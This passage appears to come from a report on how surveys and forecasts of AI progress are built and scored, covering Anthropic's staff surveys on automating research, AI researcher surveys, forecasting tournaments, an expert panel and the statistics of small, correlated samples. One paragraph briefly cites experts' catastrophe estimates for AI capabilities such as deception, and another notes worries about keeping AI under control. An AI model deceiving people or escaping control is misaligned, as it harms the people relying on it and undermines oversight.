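Anthropic surveyed a broader group for Opus 4.6 because heavy users might work on tasks that are unusually easy to automate, but it acknowledged that people need a lot of experience with a model to judge it well. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, writing about the fourfold estimate, would rather hear from employees who have thought hard about AI forecasting than from an unbiased sample. He also wants an outside organisation to run such surveys at several companies, and wants Anthropic to publish its questions and how long people spent on them.

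The results are hard to compare because the group surveyed changed. The average reported productivity gain fell from 220% with Opus 4.5 to 152% with Opus 4.6, although the newer model was generally more capable. The median was 100% both times. Anthropic attributed the more modest figures to surveying fewer heavy users. Someone who used these averages as an index would have concluded that the models were getting worse.

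The figures for replacement are also misleading. Staff's first answers hardly changed between the two models, with 5 of 16 saying yes for Opus 4.6 and 5 of 18 for Mythos Preview. The published count rose from none to five almost entirely because Anthropic held follow-up conversations about Opus 4.6 but not about Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that it suspected the Mythos Preview numbers would also fall after a clarifying dialogue, but it didn't hold one.

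That solved the problem of one-sided follow-ups but did not correct respondents' misunderstandings. Few of METR's fixes appear in the Mythos Preview survey. The sample grew by only two people, and Anthropic published neither the exact questions nor the access each person had. It again reported answers relative to a 50% threshold instead of a range of probabilities. METR had sent Anthropic its list of objections on 25 March, perhaps too late to affect the survey.

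Anthropic read the results as consistent with Mythos Preview not being a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Zvi Mowshowitz objected on LessWrong, an online forum, that this was the wrong test. As a reader restated his point, Anthropic needed to ask whether the results ruled out the model being a replacement, and they didn't. Five yes answers out of 18 fit either conclusion, especially since the company suspects that some of the five misunderstood the question.

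### After the survey lost its central role

By then, Anthropic had changed the threshold. Under version 3.1 of its policy, a model crossed the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The survey still asked about the old threshold of one entry-level researcher.

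For Mythos Preview, the main evidence was the Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement, based on talking to employees and watching the company's research. The officer concluded that the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgement, and it held its conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model. An officer's overall impression may be better informed than the survey METR had criticised, but it is even harder to check, because the survey had known questions and countable answers.

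Anthropic did introduce something closer to the indicators METR wanted, a combined score from hundreds of benchmarks that tracks how fast its models improve. The recent rate of improvement was between 1.9 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where the company divided the period. Anthropic still had to ask its staff what had caused the acceleration, and those responsible for the gains said they had made them without much help from AI.

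Some employees had also claimed early on that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. Anthropic looked into these claims and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than first thought or different in kind. The company acknowledged that it had introduced some selection bias by concentrating on positive claims. It had done something similar with the five respondents in February, when it rechecked the answers that made the model look capable and left the others alone.

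Anthropic has reached conclusions about many models without needing a survey. The evaluations of AI research ability it listed for Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model, do not include one. In May 2026, Anthropic decided that Opus 4.8 had not crossed the threshold, because its abilities fell between those of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 open with similar comparisons to more capable models. Comparing models saves effort, but the conclusion about Opus 4.8 is only as reliable as the officer's judgement of Mythos Preview.

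A comparison of this kind doesn't work for a model that is more capable than all its predecessors. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic instead judged its most capable models by whether AI had doubled the pace of research. A commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives the company's rating for automated research as "low", up from "very low" in February, and notes that Anthropic was less confident in it. Staff opinion was still part of the evidence, since METR used the company's employee surveys in its assessment that autumn.

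## How accurate and how stable are forecasts of AI milestones?

The 16 Anthropic employees who judged Opus 4.6 were making a forecast, but the company set no rule for checking it, so there is no record of how accurate their answers were. Such records do exist for three other groups: researchers who publish on AI, participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament, and a panel of experts who have answered questions about once a month since mid-2025. These groups' answers resemble the expectations component of a sentiment index, but they are dates and probabilities, which can be checked against events.

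### Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2023

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. For each milestone, a respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three points to estimate how likely that person thought the milestone was by any given year, then averaged the curves. The forecast date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

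The most ambitious question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another was about the full automation of labour, when machines can do the same for every occupation.

| Year with a 50% chance | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines better at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
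| Machines better at every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The forecast date for all tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in little more than a year. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. News is the most likely cause of the larger change, because the questions were nearly the same in both surveys, and the researchers added in 2023 from other conferences and journals held similar opinions to the rest. We can't yet know whether 13 years was the right amount, since none of the forecast dates has arrived.

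Forecasts for narrower tasks changed less. Across the 32 tasks in both of the last two surveys, the forecast date moved one year earlier on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. But compared with 2016, 15 of 18 tasks had moved later. Dates would move later like this if respondents tend to give the same answer, such as "about ten years off", whenever they are asked.

One question in these surveys had the form of a sentiment question. Respondents said whether progress in their area had been faster in the first or the second half of their time working in it. In 2016, 67% chose the second half and 10% the first, a relative value of 0.87. The shares were 56% and 18% in 2022, and 60% and 17% in 2023. With 2016 as the base period, the Conference Board's method gives index values of 100, 87 and 90. The index would therefore have risen three points in 2023, when the main forecast moved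 13 years earlier, but remained below its 2016 level.

### What a change of wording does

The researchers randomly assigned respondents one of two versions of every question about dates. Half of the respondents gave the probability of a milestone by fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The other half gave the number of years until the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. If someone has settled beliefs, her answers to either version should fit the same probability curve. For example, someone who thinks machines have an even chance of doing every task within 20 years would answer "50%" when asked about 20 years and "20 years" when asked about 50%.

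In 2023, respondents who were given fixed years and asked how likely AI was to be able to do all tasks by then put the 50% point 34 years away. Those who were given fixed probabilities and asked for the years put it 17 years away. Fixed years had also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Nobody has established why, though respondents may take the years offered as a hint about what is plausible, as they can with the ranges in a question about inflation.

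If an organiser switched from one version to the other between rounds, the forecast would move by 17 years without any change of opinion, more than it shifted after ChatGPT. But AI Impacts used both versions in both rounds, so the choice of version can't explain that shift. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

The gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations is larger still. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Yet the 2023 forecasts are 69 years apart, and the gap exceeded 60 years in all three surveys. Differences in the questions may explain some of it. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. For the occupation question, respondents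 first had to estimate when four particular jobs, including surgeon, would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Working through these hard cases may have made full automation seem more distant.

Grace and colleagues also estimated timelines less directly, by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it, then extrapolating at that rate. The median result was 19 years, close to the 24 years for all tasks and far below the 93 for all occupations. The agreement gives some reason to prefer the question about tasks, but two estimates from the same people can share an error.

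### Which milestones has AI reached?

Respondents in 2023 gave 33 of 39 narrower tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. They put the chance at 50% or more by 2028 for both building a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tuning an open language model without help. AI agents now do both. They also write simple programs from a specification, produce good school essays, and find and patch security flaws, which were also on the list.

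The most striking early arrival is in mathematics. The forecast dates for four of the 39 tasks were so distant that the researchers plotted them on a separate scale reaching 2150. These tasks were solving a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000), proving theorems worth publishing, writing a machine-learning paper and wiring a house. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers and one of the seven problems. The next day, two organisations behind Lean, the language in which a computer checked the proof, endorsed it. Alpöge guided the search, so a strict reader might say that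 AI has not yet solved such a problem alone. If the proof counts, AI reached two of the four most distant tasks about three years after the survey.

If the forecasts were well calibrated, about half of the tasks would become feasible before their 50% dates, so an early arrival does not by itself show that a forecast was wrong. However, the tasks are not independent tests of calibration, because one improvement in language models can make writing essays, coding and translating feasible at the same time. It is also hard to establish that a task missed its date, because a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to. If none of them tries, it remains unclear whether the task was feasible.

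### The forecasting tournament of 2022

A better test comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included both specialists in fields such as AI and climate and "superforecasters", people who had excelled in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

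Both groups underestimated AI progress. The next table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had given to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
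| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these were four yes-or-no questions, the experts' Brier score would be 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82. Someone who said 50% each time would have scored better, at 0.25. That comparison is harsh because all four events happened, so any cautious forecaster would score badly on them. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

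Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their smaller errors on AI may reflect a general tendency to expect fast progress rather than greater knowledge of AI. Their errors were larger than the superforecasters' on climate technology, where progress was slow. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against a median forecast of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from domain experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The staff of an AI company may also tend to expect fast progress, which could be mistaken for foresight after a few years of rapid progress.

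The institute also compared the participants' forecasts with two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's and perhaps slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly, which favours simple rules. Consumer sentiment mostly failed a similar test.

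Over a single year, forecasters have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a separate survey and finds that the median forecast was basically right on two benchmarks, one in AI research and one in advanced mathematics, and fairly close on two more. The exception was Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents had justified their forecasts by Cybench's difficulty rather than by extrapolating from its past scores. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

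### A panel that answers every month

The institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to follow the same people's forecasts and score them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, who include leading computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and technical staff at AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Each monthly round, or wave, has its own theme. In the first three waves, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their reasoning in writing.

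For most quantities, panellists give low, middle and high estimates, so the analysts can separate each person's uncertainty from disagreement between people. Each source accounts for about half of the total variation.

Panellists from industry gave much the same forecasts as the others. Across 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. But a distinctive view among frontier developers' staff could easily go undetected, because only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia mainly makes chips. The heads of the leading companies, at least, were publicly predicting much faster progress than the panel's median expert.

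### The question about a Millennium Prize problem

Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially assist in solving one. The median expert's estimate was 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Alpöge and Claude produced their proof 14 months later.

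LEAP's question resolves as yes if two conditions are met. The Clay Institute must credibly report that a solution has been found, either by AI or by people who testify that AI substantially assisted them. A majority of five specialist mathematicians must then agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution probably couldn't have been produced without it. In early December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) discussed Alpöge's announcement. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute will not pay the prize until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it. LEAP's rule doesn't require payment, so the question will probably resolve as yes, though the five mathematicians have yet to give their view.

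If it does so before the end of 2027, the median expert's three answers will have squared errors of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16. Their average is 0.54, about twice the 0.25 that would result from answering 50% for every date. But one surprise isn't enough to tell whether the experts' probabilities were too low in general.

The panellists' written reasons are more revealing than the score. Many of those with low forecasts pointed out that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, which they thought made 2027 and 2030 nearly impossible. They were forecasting the award, while others were forecasting the solution. The 10% therefore partly reflects beliefs about the prize timetable, though we can't tell how much. Panellists also disagreed about how much help counts as substantial. Others with low forecasts argued that AI could apply known techniques but lacked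 the creativity for such problems, and the proof is evidence against that claim.

### Other early results

Four more LEAP questions have partial outcomes.

| Question | Median expert | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark (asked November–December 2025) | 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by end of 2026 (April–May 2026) | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
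| Year in which AI beats superforecasters' score on ForecastBench (report of February 2026) | 2030 | Probable parity by July 2026 |
| Year by which the US, UK or EU restricts an AI model's initial release on safety grounds, with 50% chance (May–June 2026) | 2030 | None that counts |

The programming forecast looks worst. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the experts' figure for 2030 almost at once. According to a reader's comment on the report, the hard set then had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven points. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the best earlier models had solved one each. The median forecast for 2026 amounted to about two problems. The experts' forecasts were too low, but on such a small test, a few problems can make a forecast look very wrong.

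METR measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a human expert. The record for AI models was 1.5 hours when the eighth wave of the survey opened on 20 April. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR's test of Mythos Preview, published three days before the survey closed, raised the record to within 18 minutes of the experts' median forecast for the end of the year.

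ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with those superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster on the panel expected AI to match the superforecasters' score in 2028, while experts gave 2030 and the public 2033. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) recounts that by July the institute that runs ForecastBench had announced that the best AI systems were probably level with skilled human forecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human side of the comparison is a single exercise from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but several superforecasters on the panel had made the same point when they predicted an early date. They expected AI to reach the score soon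 but thought it would mean little, so their early dates are not a sign of enthusiasm about AI.

Two days after the ninth wave closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that this didn't settle the question about restrictions because the rule covers only initial releases and the models were already public. Someone who had expected governments to intervene soon gets no credit, despite being right in substance. Under a looser rule, the institute would have had to decide the case after the fact, and the panel's scores would have depended on its decision.

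### When 23% was not a probability

LEAP's first wave included a question about general AI progress. Panellists read three descriptions of the world in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid one, AI does years of research in days or months, and no freelance programmer can outperform it. The question asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for progress so far. The white paper, however, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. In November 2025, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw* (2025), pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability.

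Two experts could both answer 23% and hold very different beliefs. Suppose one of them puts the chance of rapid progress at 23% and expects the whole panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and nobody to choose it otherwise. Her expected share is 23%. The other puts the chance at 10%, and thinks 95% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 15% would choose it if it didn't. His expected share is 0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 15%, which is also 23%.

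The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction can't fix the data, because an unknown number of respondents probably made the same mistake and gave their own probability of rapid progress. The error affects only one of the 18 questions in the first three waves, but that question came closest to asking how fast AI would advance.

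The institute had good reason to word the question indirectly, because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas a vote can be counted. In its eighth wave, it used a cleaner version, asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The answer is a real probability, although it still combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel.

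The three scenarios also fit some expectations and possible outcomes poorly. The white paper summarises the slow scenario as a plateau near current abilities, but in the full description AI handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots load dishwashers in some homes. A panellist who expected less than this had no suitable option. The slow scenario also has AI rarely producing new solutions to difficult problems, which the Riemann proof already makes doubtful. By 2030, mathematics may fit the rapid scenario while household robots fit the slow one, and panellists will then have to decide which matters more before voting.

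### How answers changed in nine months

The eighth wave was the first to repeat a question from the institute's first wave. Panellists gave probabilities for AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed.

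The institute compared the same people's answers to the same question, so neither new wording nor a change of respondents can explain these rises. News about AI is a plausible cause. The averages changed little, but some individual forecasts changed more. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 15% raised their forecast by more than a full level and 11% lowered theirs by as much. Some had presumably interpreted the same news in opposite ways. Others may have had no firm view and given a different number nine months later. To distinguish these explanations, the institute would have to repeat the question after a week or two, when little had happened, and see how much answers still varied.

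The panel's best evidence on stability comes from a question that the institute considers inherently subjective and said from the start it would not resolve. No outcome will therefore show whether the revisions were justified.

The new question about general intelligence shows how easily a date can mislead, even when people answer the right question. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general intelligence exists and, if they did, a 50% chance that they would agree by 2050. Multiplying the two gives about a 40% chance by 2050. The median expert put the conditional chance at 75% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065. A headline saying experts expect general intelligence by 2050 would leave out the one-in-five chance that it doesn't arrive this century.

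### Forecasts of harm

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so a good record on near-term questions would not show whose forecasts of disaster to trust. The wording of a question affects these risk estimates at least as much as it affects the dates forecast for milestones. Between 38% and 51% of respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the version of the question.

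In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026) instead let people name their own worries. They analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. When asked for the one thing that most worried them about AI, only 3% of respondents named existential risk. Deliberate malicious use was the most common answer (11%), followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Another 4% named the problem of keeping AI under control.

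O'Donovan and colleagues see the 3% as a corrective to the attention extinction receives, and they criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as people with privileged knowledge of the future. But the results don't contradict each other. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and regards a flood of misinformation as certain can reasonably name misinformation as her main worry. The open question shows that few researchers thought of extinction first when unprompted. It yields one topic per person and no probability, so it can't show how many of the other 97% consider extinction possible.

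The London survey also provides a small test of how prompting affects answers. When respondents chose from a list of possible harms, the use of personal data without consent was among the three most common choices. When they wrote their own answers, only 4% mentioned privacy. Some drop was inevitable because they could choose several items from the list but could write only one worry. Even so, an organiser using only the list would have ranked privacy much higher than one using only the open question.

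When experts are asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, their estimates can be very high. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. For dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, the average estimate was 21.5%. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on the scale of a global collapse of democracy.

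These figures are hard to reconcile with LEAP's ninth wave. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it occurred, would come by 2031. Together these imply a chance of about 16% by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher figure for a single category of risk over a similar period, although their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high.

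Some of the difference comes from the definitions, since only the Delphi study counted damage to institutions. Some also comes from Saeri and colleagues reporting averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while LEAP reports medians. Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts may have had different harms in mind for the same risk, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. They describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

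The 24 answers also don't give the probability that at least one catastrophe will happen. That probability can't be lower than the largest single figure, 21.5%. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, it would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the experts' answers are compatible with a wide range of values, and a survey would have to ask for the overall probability directly.

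## What fails when the population is small and not drawn at random?

The Michigan survey uses about 1,000 households each month to estimate consumer sentiment across the whole country. The researchers pick the addresses at random, and most of the households have never met. An AI company's technical staff test the same models and talk to each other every day, so their answers are less likely to be independent. They also choose whether to respond, so those who do may not represent the rest.

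A survey of AI developers' staff can misrepresent what they think, or it can accurately report an opinion that is wrong. The textbook formulas for sampling error address only the first problem.

### Sampling error in a small company

A small population has one advantage. Pollsters who question half of it have less left to guess than pollsters who question the same number of people from a whole country. Statisticians allow for this with the finite population correction. For a random sample of n people from a population of N, they multiply the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) by:

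√((N − n) / (N − 1))

Suppose 100 people answer a question and 60% say yes. In a national survey, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points. In a company with 200 technical staff, the finite population correction multiplies that by 0.71, which gives 3.5 points. If all 200 answered, the standard error would be zero.

Even with the correction, a relative value can be imprecise because it leaves out neutral answers. Suppose 60 of the 100 respondents choose the neutral answer, 20 are favourable and 20 are unfavourable. The relative value is 0.50, but it depends on only 40 people, so its standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40), or about 0.08. With a base value of 0.50, the standard error of the index is about 16 points before the correction and 11 after it. One person who switches from unfavourable to favourable raises the question's index by 5 points.

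If the organisers drew a new random sample of 100 each quarter, the result on this question would have to move by about 31 points, even with the correction, for them to be 95% confident that opinion had changed. Averaging five questions would lower that threshold to 14 points if the answers were unrelated, but people who are favourable on one question are often favourable on the next, so the threshold would probably be higher. For comparison, the Conference Board's "roaring" rise of November 2026 was 11.4 points.

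Michigan's balance score for the same answers is 100, with a standard error of 6 points before the correction. The person who switches sides moves it by 2 points instead of 5, so the balance score is steadier but no better at detecting a real change of this kind.

The correction also assumes a random sample. If the 100 are simply the people who felt like answering, there is no reason to trust the smaller standard error.

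### What 0 of 16 can establish

After its follow-up conversations, Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. If the 16 had been a random sample of staff with similar experience, and a share p of such staff held that belief, the chance that none of the 16 held it would be (1 − p)¹⁶. This falls to 5% when p is about 17%. At 95% confidence, Anthropic could therefore have ruled out only shares above about 17%, so one in six of these staff might still have held the belief.

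A small population hardly reduces the uncertainty here either. Even if the company had only 100 such staff, up to 15 of them could have held the belief. To bring the upper limit below 1% in a large population, Anthropic would have needed about 300 people who all said no. For Mythos Preview, 5 of 18 said yes, which is consistent with a rate between 10% and 53% among similar staff.

These limits are separate from whether the staff were right. If every employee had responded and all had said no, there would have been no sampling error, but the model might still have been able to do the job.

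### When colleagues make the same mistakes

Averaging forecasts improves them because individual errors partly cancel. According to *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, the usual statistical explanation assumes that people are right on average and that their errors are not positively correlated. Both assumptions can easily be false for a group of colleagues.

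The cost of correlated errors can be calculated. Suppose n engineers forecast a benchmark score without any overall bias, each person's error has variance σ², and r is the correlation between any two people's errors. The variance of the average error is:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

An average of m independent forecasts would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasts that the correlated ones are worth:

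m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Respondents | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.4 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 130 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called the upper limits on the precision and value of such information "remarkably low". Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, shows that interchangeable experts are worth at most 1/r independent opinions, however many are asked, where r is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.3, a poll of 130 colleagues is worth about three independent opinions, and a poll of 16 is worth almost as much.

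Ignoring the correlation between engineers' errors makes their average forecast look far too precise. If each engineer is typically off by 10 points, the average of 130 forecasts would typically be off by 0.9 points with independent errors and by 5.5 points with a correlation of 0.3.

The 0.3 is only an illustration, and experts in other fields have often agreed more closely than that. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual page sales from the same five facts. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. Other studies found 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. However, the formula needs the correlation between forecasters' errors. Correlations between their forecasts can overstate the problem, because two excellent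 forecasters will agree simply by being right.

Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied errors directly by averaging the forecasts of randomly chosen groups of different sizes from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, 1968 to 2023. The squared error of even a large group's average was about 80% of a single forecaster's for economic growth and about 60% for inflation. In their model these percentages equal r, so 40 forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones for growth and 1.6 for inflation.

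Under the same model, averaging five people's forecasts gives 80% of the improvement available from averaging, and ten gives 90%, whatever the value of r. Diebold and his co-authors conclude that 5 to 10 representative forecasters are enough to get most of the gains. An AI company may still have good reasons to ask 130 people, such as comparing teams or protecting anonymity, but it shouldn't expect their average forecast to be much more accurate than that of ten well-chosen people.

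Experts' errors are correlated largely because they use the same information. In the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, participants tend to overstate or understate growth together, which *Learning from Forecast Errors* (2020) attributes to their shared public data. In Broomell and Budescu's model, judges agree more when they give similar weight to each piece of information, and less when their judgements are noisy. Engineers at one company see the same internal test results, and many have similar training. They may also ask the same AI model for advice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes this as a new kind of social influence, since many people can privately consult one source that they all regard as authoritative.

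Discussion can increase the correlation further. Davis-Stober (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, notes that seeing one another's predictions makes people's answers more similar and can reduce the group's accuracy. Other studies have found that exchanging estimates helps, so organisers needn't ban discussion, but they should collect a first answer before it starts. METR describes Anthropic's 130-person productivity poll as a poll on Slack, a workplace chat service. If respondents could see earlier votes, the later answers were less independent.

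An experiment with AI models shows that agreement can grow without any gain in accuracy. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 models questions that call for rough numerical estimates. Averaging 30 answers from the same model typically reduced the error by only 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced it by at least 74%. Three rounds of debate narrowed the differences between answers by 93% but left the shared error unchanged. People may behave differently, but close agreement among a company's engineers after a meeting does not prove that they are right.

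### Who doesn't answer

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in their views from those who don't. Its size is the share of people who didn't answer multiplied by the difference between the two groups. Suppose 30% of a company's staff respond, and 60% of them expect a serious incident next year. If only 30% of the non-respondents expect one, the true figure is 39%, and the survey overstates it by 21 points (70% × 30 points). Inviting more people won't reduce this error if the same kinds of people reply.

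In METR's survey of technical workers, METR's own staff and their contacts responded at a much higher rate than the people it emailed, 2% of whom responded. Since METR's staff reported the smallest gains, the overall result depended partly on how many of them took part. METR paid about 70% of participants, $200 on average, and still thinks its results plausibly suffer from significant selection bias.

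A low response rate matters most when interest in the subject affects both who replies and what they say. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted completed its 2023 survey. When Grace (2024) presented the results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader objected that the many researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey. The reader acknowledged that AI Impacts had taken steps to reduce the problem. Nobody can calculate how well those steps worked without knowing the views of the other 85%.

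Household pollsters can correct some imbalances in who responds because they know each group's size from the census. An outside organisation surveying an AI company often has no such totals. Suppose the company has 400 product engineers and 100 safety researchers, and 40 people from each group respond. A serious incident is expected by 20% of the engineers who respond and 60% of the safety researchers. The unweighted result is 40%. Weighting each group by its true size gives 28%, but the pollster can do this only if the company reveals its headcounts.

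Weighting also reduces precision. Each engineer's answer now counts four times as much as a safety researcher's, so chance errors in the engineers' answers matter more. By the standard formula for unequal weights, the 80 respondents provide about as much precision as 59 equally weighted ones. And if the engineers who responded are more worried than those who didn't, weighting by team won't correct the resulting bias.

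### Staff who leave

An index can also change because people resign. Suppose 100 employees answer a question about safeguards, and 60 expect improvement while 40 expect deterioration. The relative value is 0.60, which the organisers set to 100. By the next quarter, 15 of the pessimists have left and the company hasn't replaced them. The relative value is now 60 out of 85, or 0.71, and the index has risen to 118 even though nobody has changed their mind. If the 15 resigned because they were worried about safety, their departures should concern the index's readers, but the index would show an improvement.

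Hiring can have the same effect. A fast-growing company might add many people who joined because they were excited about its latest model, and their answers would outweigh those of the original staff. Organisers can check for this by reporting the overall change alongside the change among people who answered both times.

Even stable panels lose members. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has had about 40 participants at a time since 1990, and they have stayed for 15 quarters on average. If 5% of an AI company's panel left each quarter, 54% of the original members would remain after three years. Former employees could continue to answer, which would keep those who resigned over safety in the sample. But former employees would no longer see unreleased models, so their forecasts would gradually come to resemble those of outsiders.

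### Two surveys of hand-picked experts

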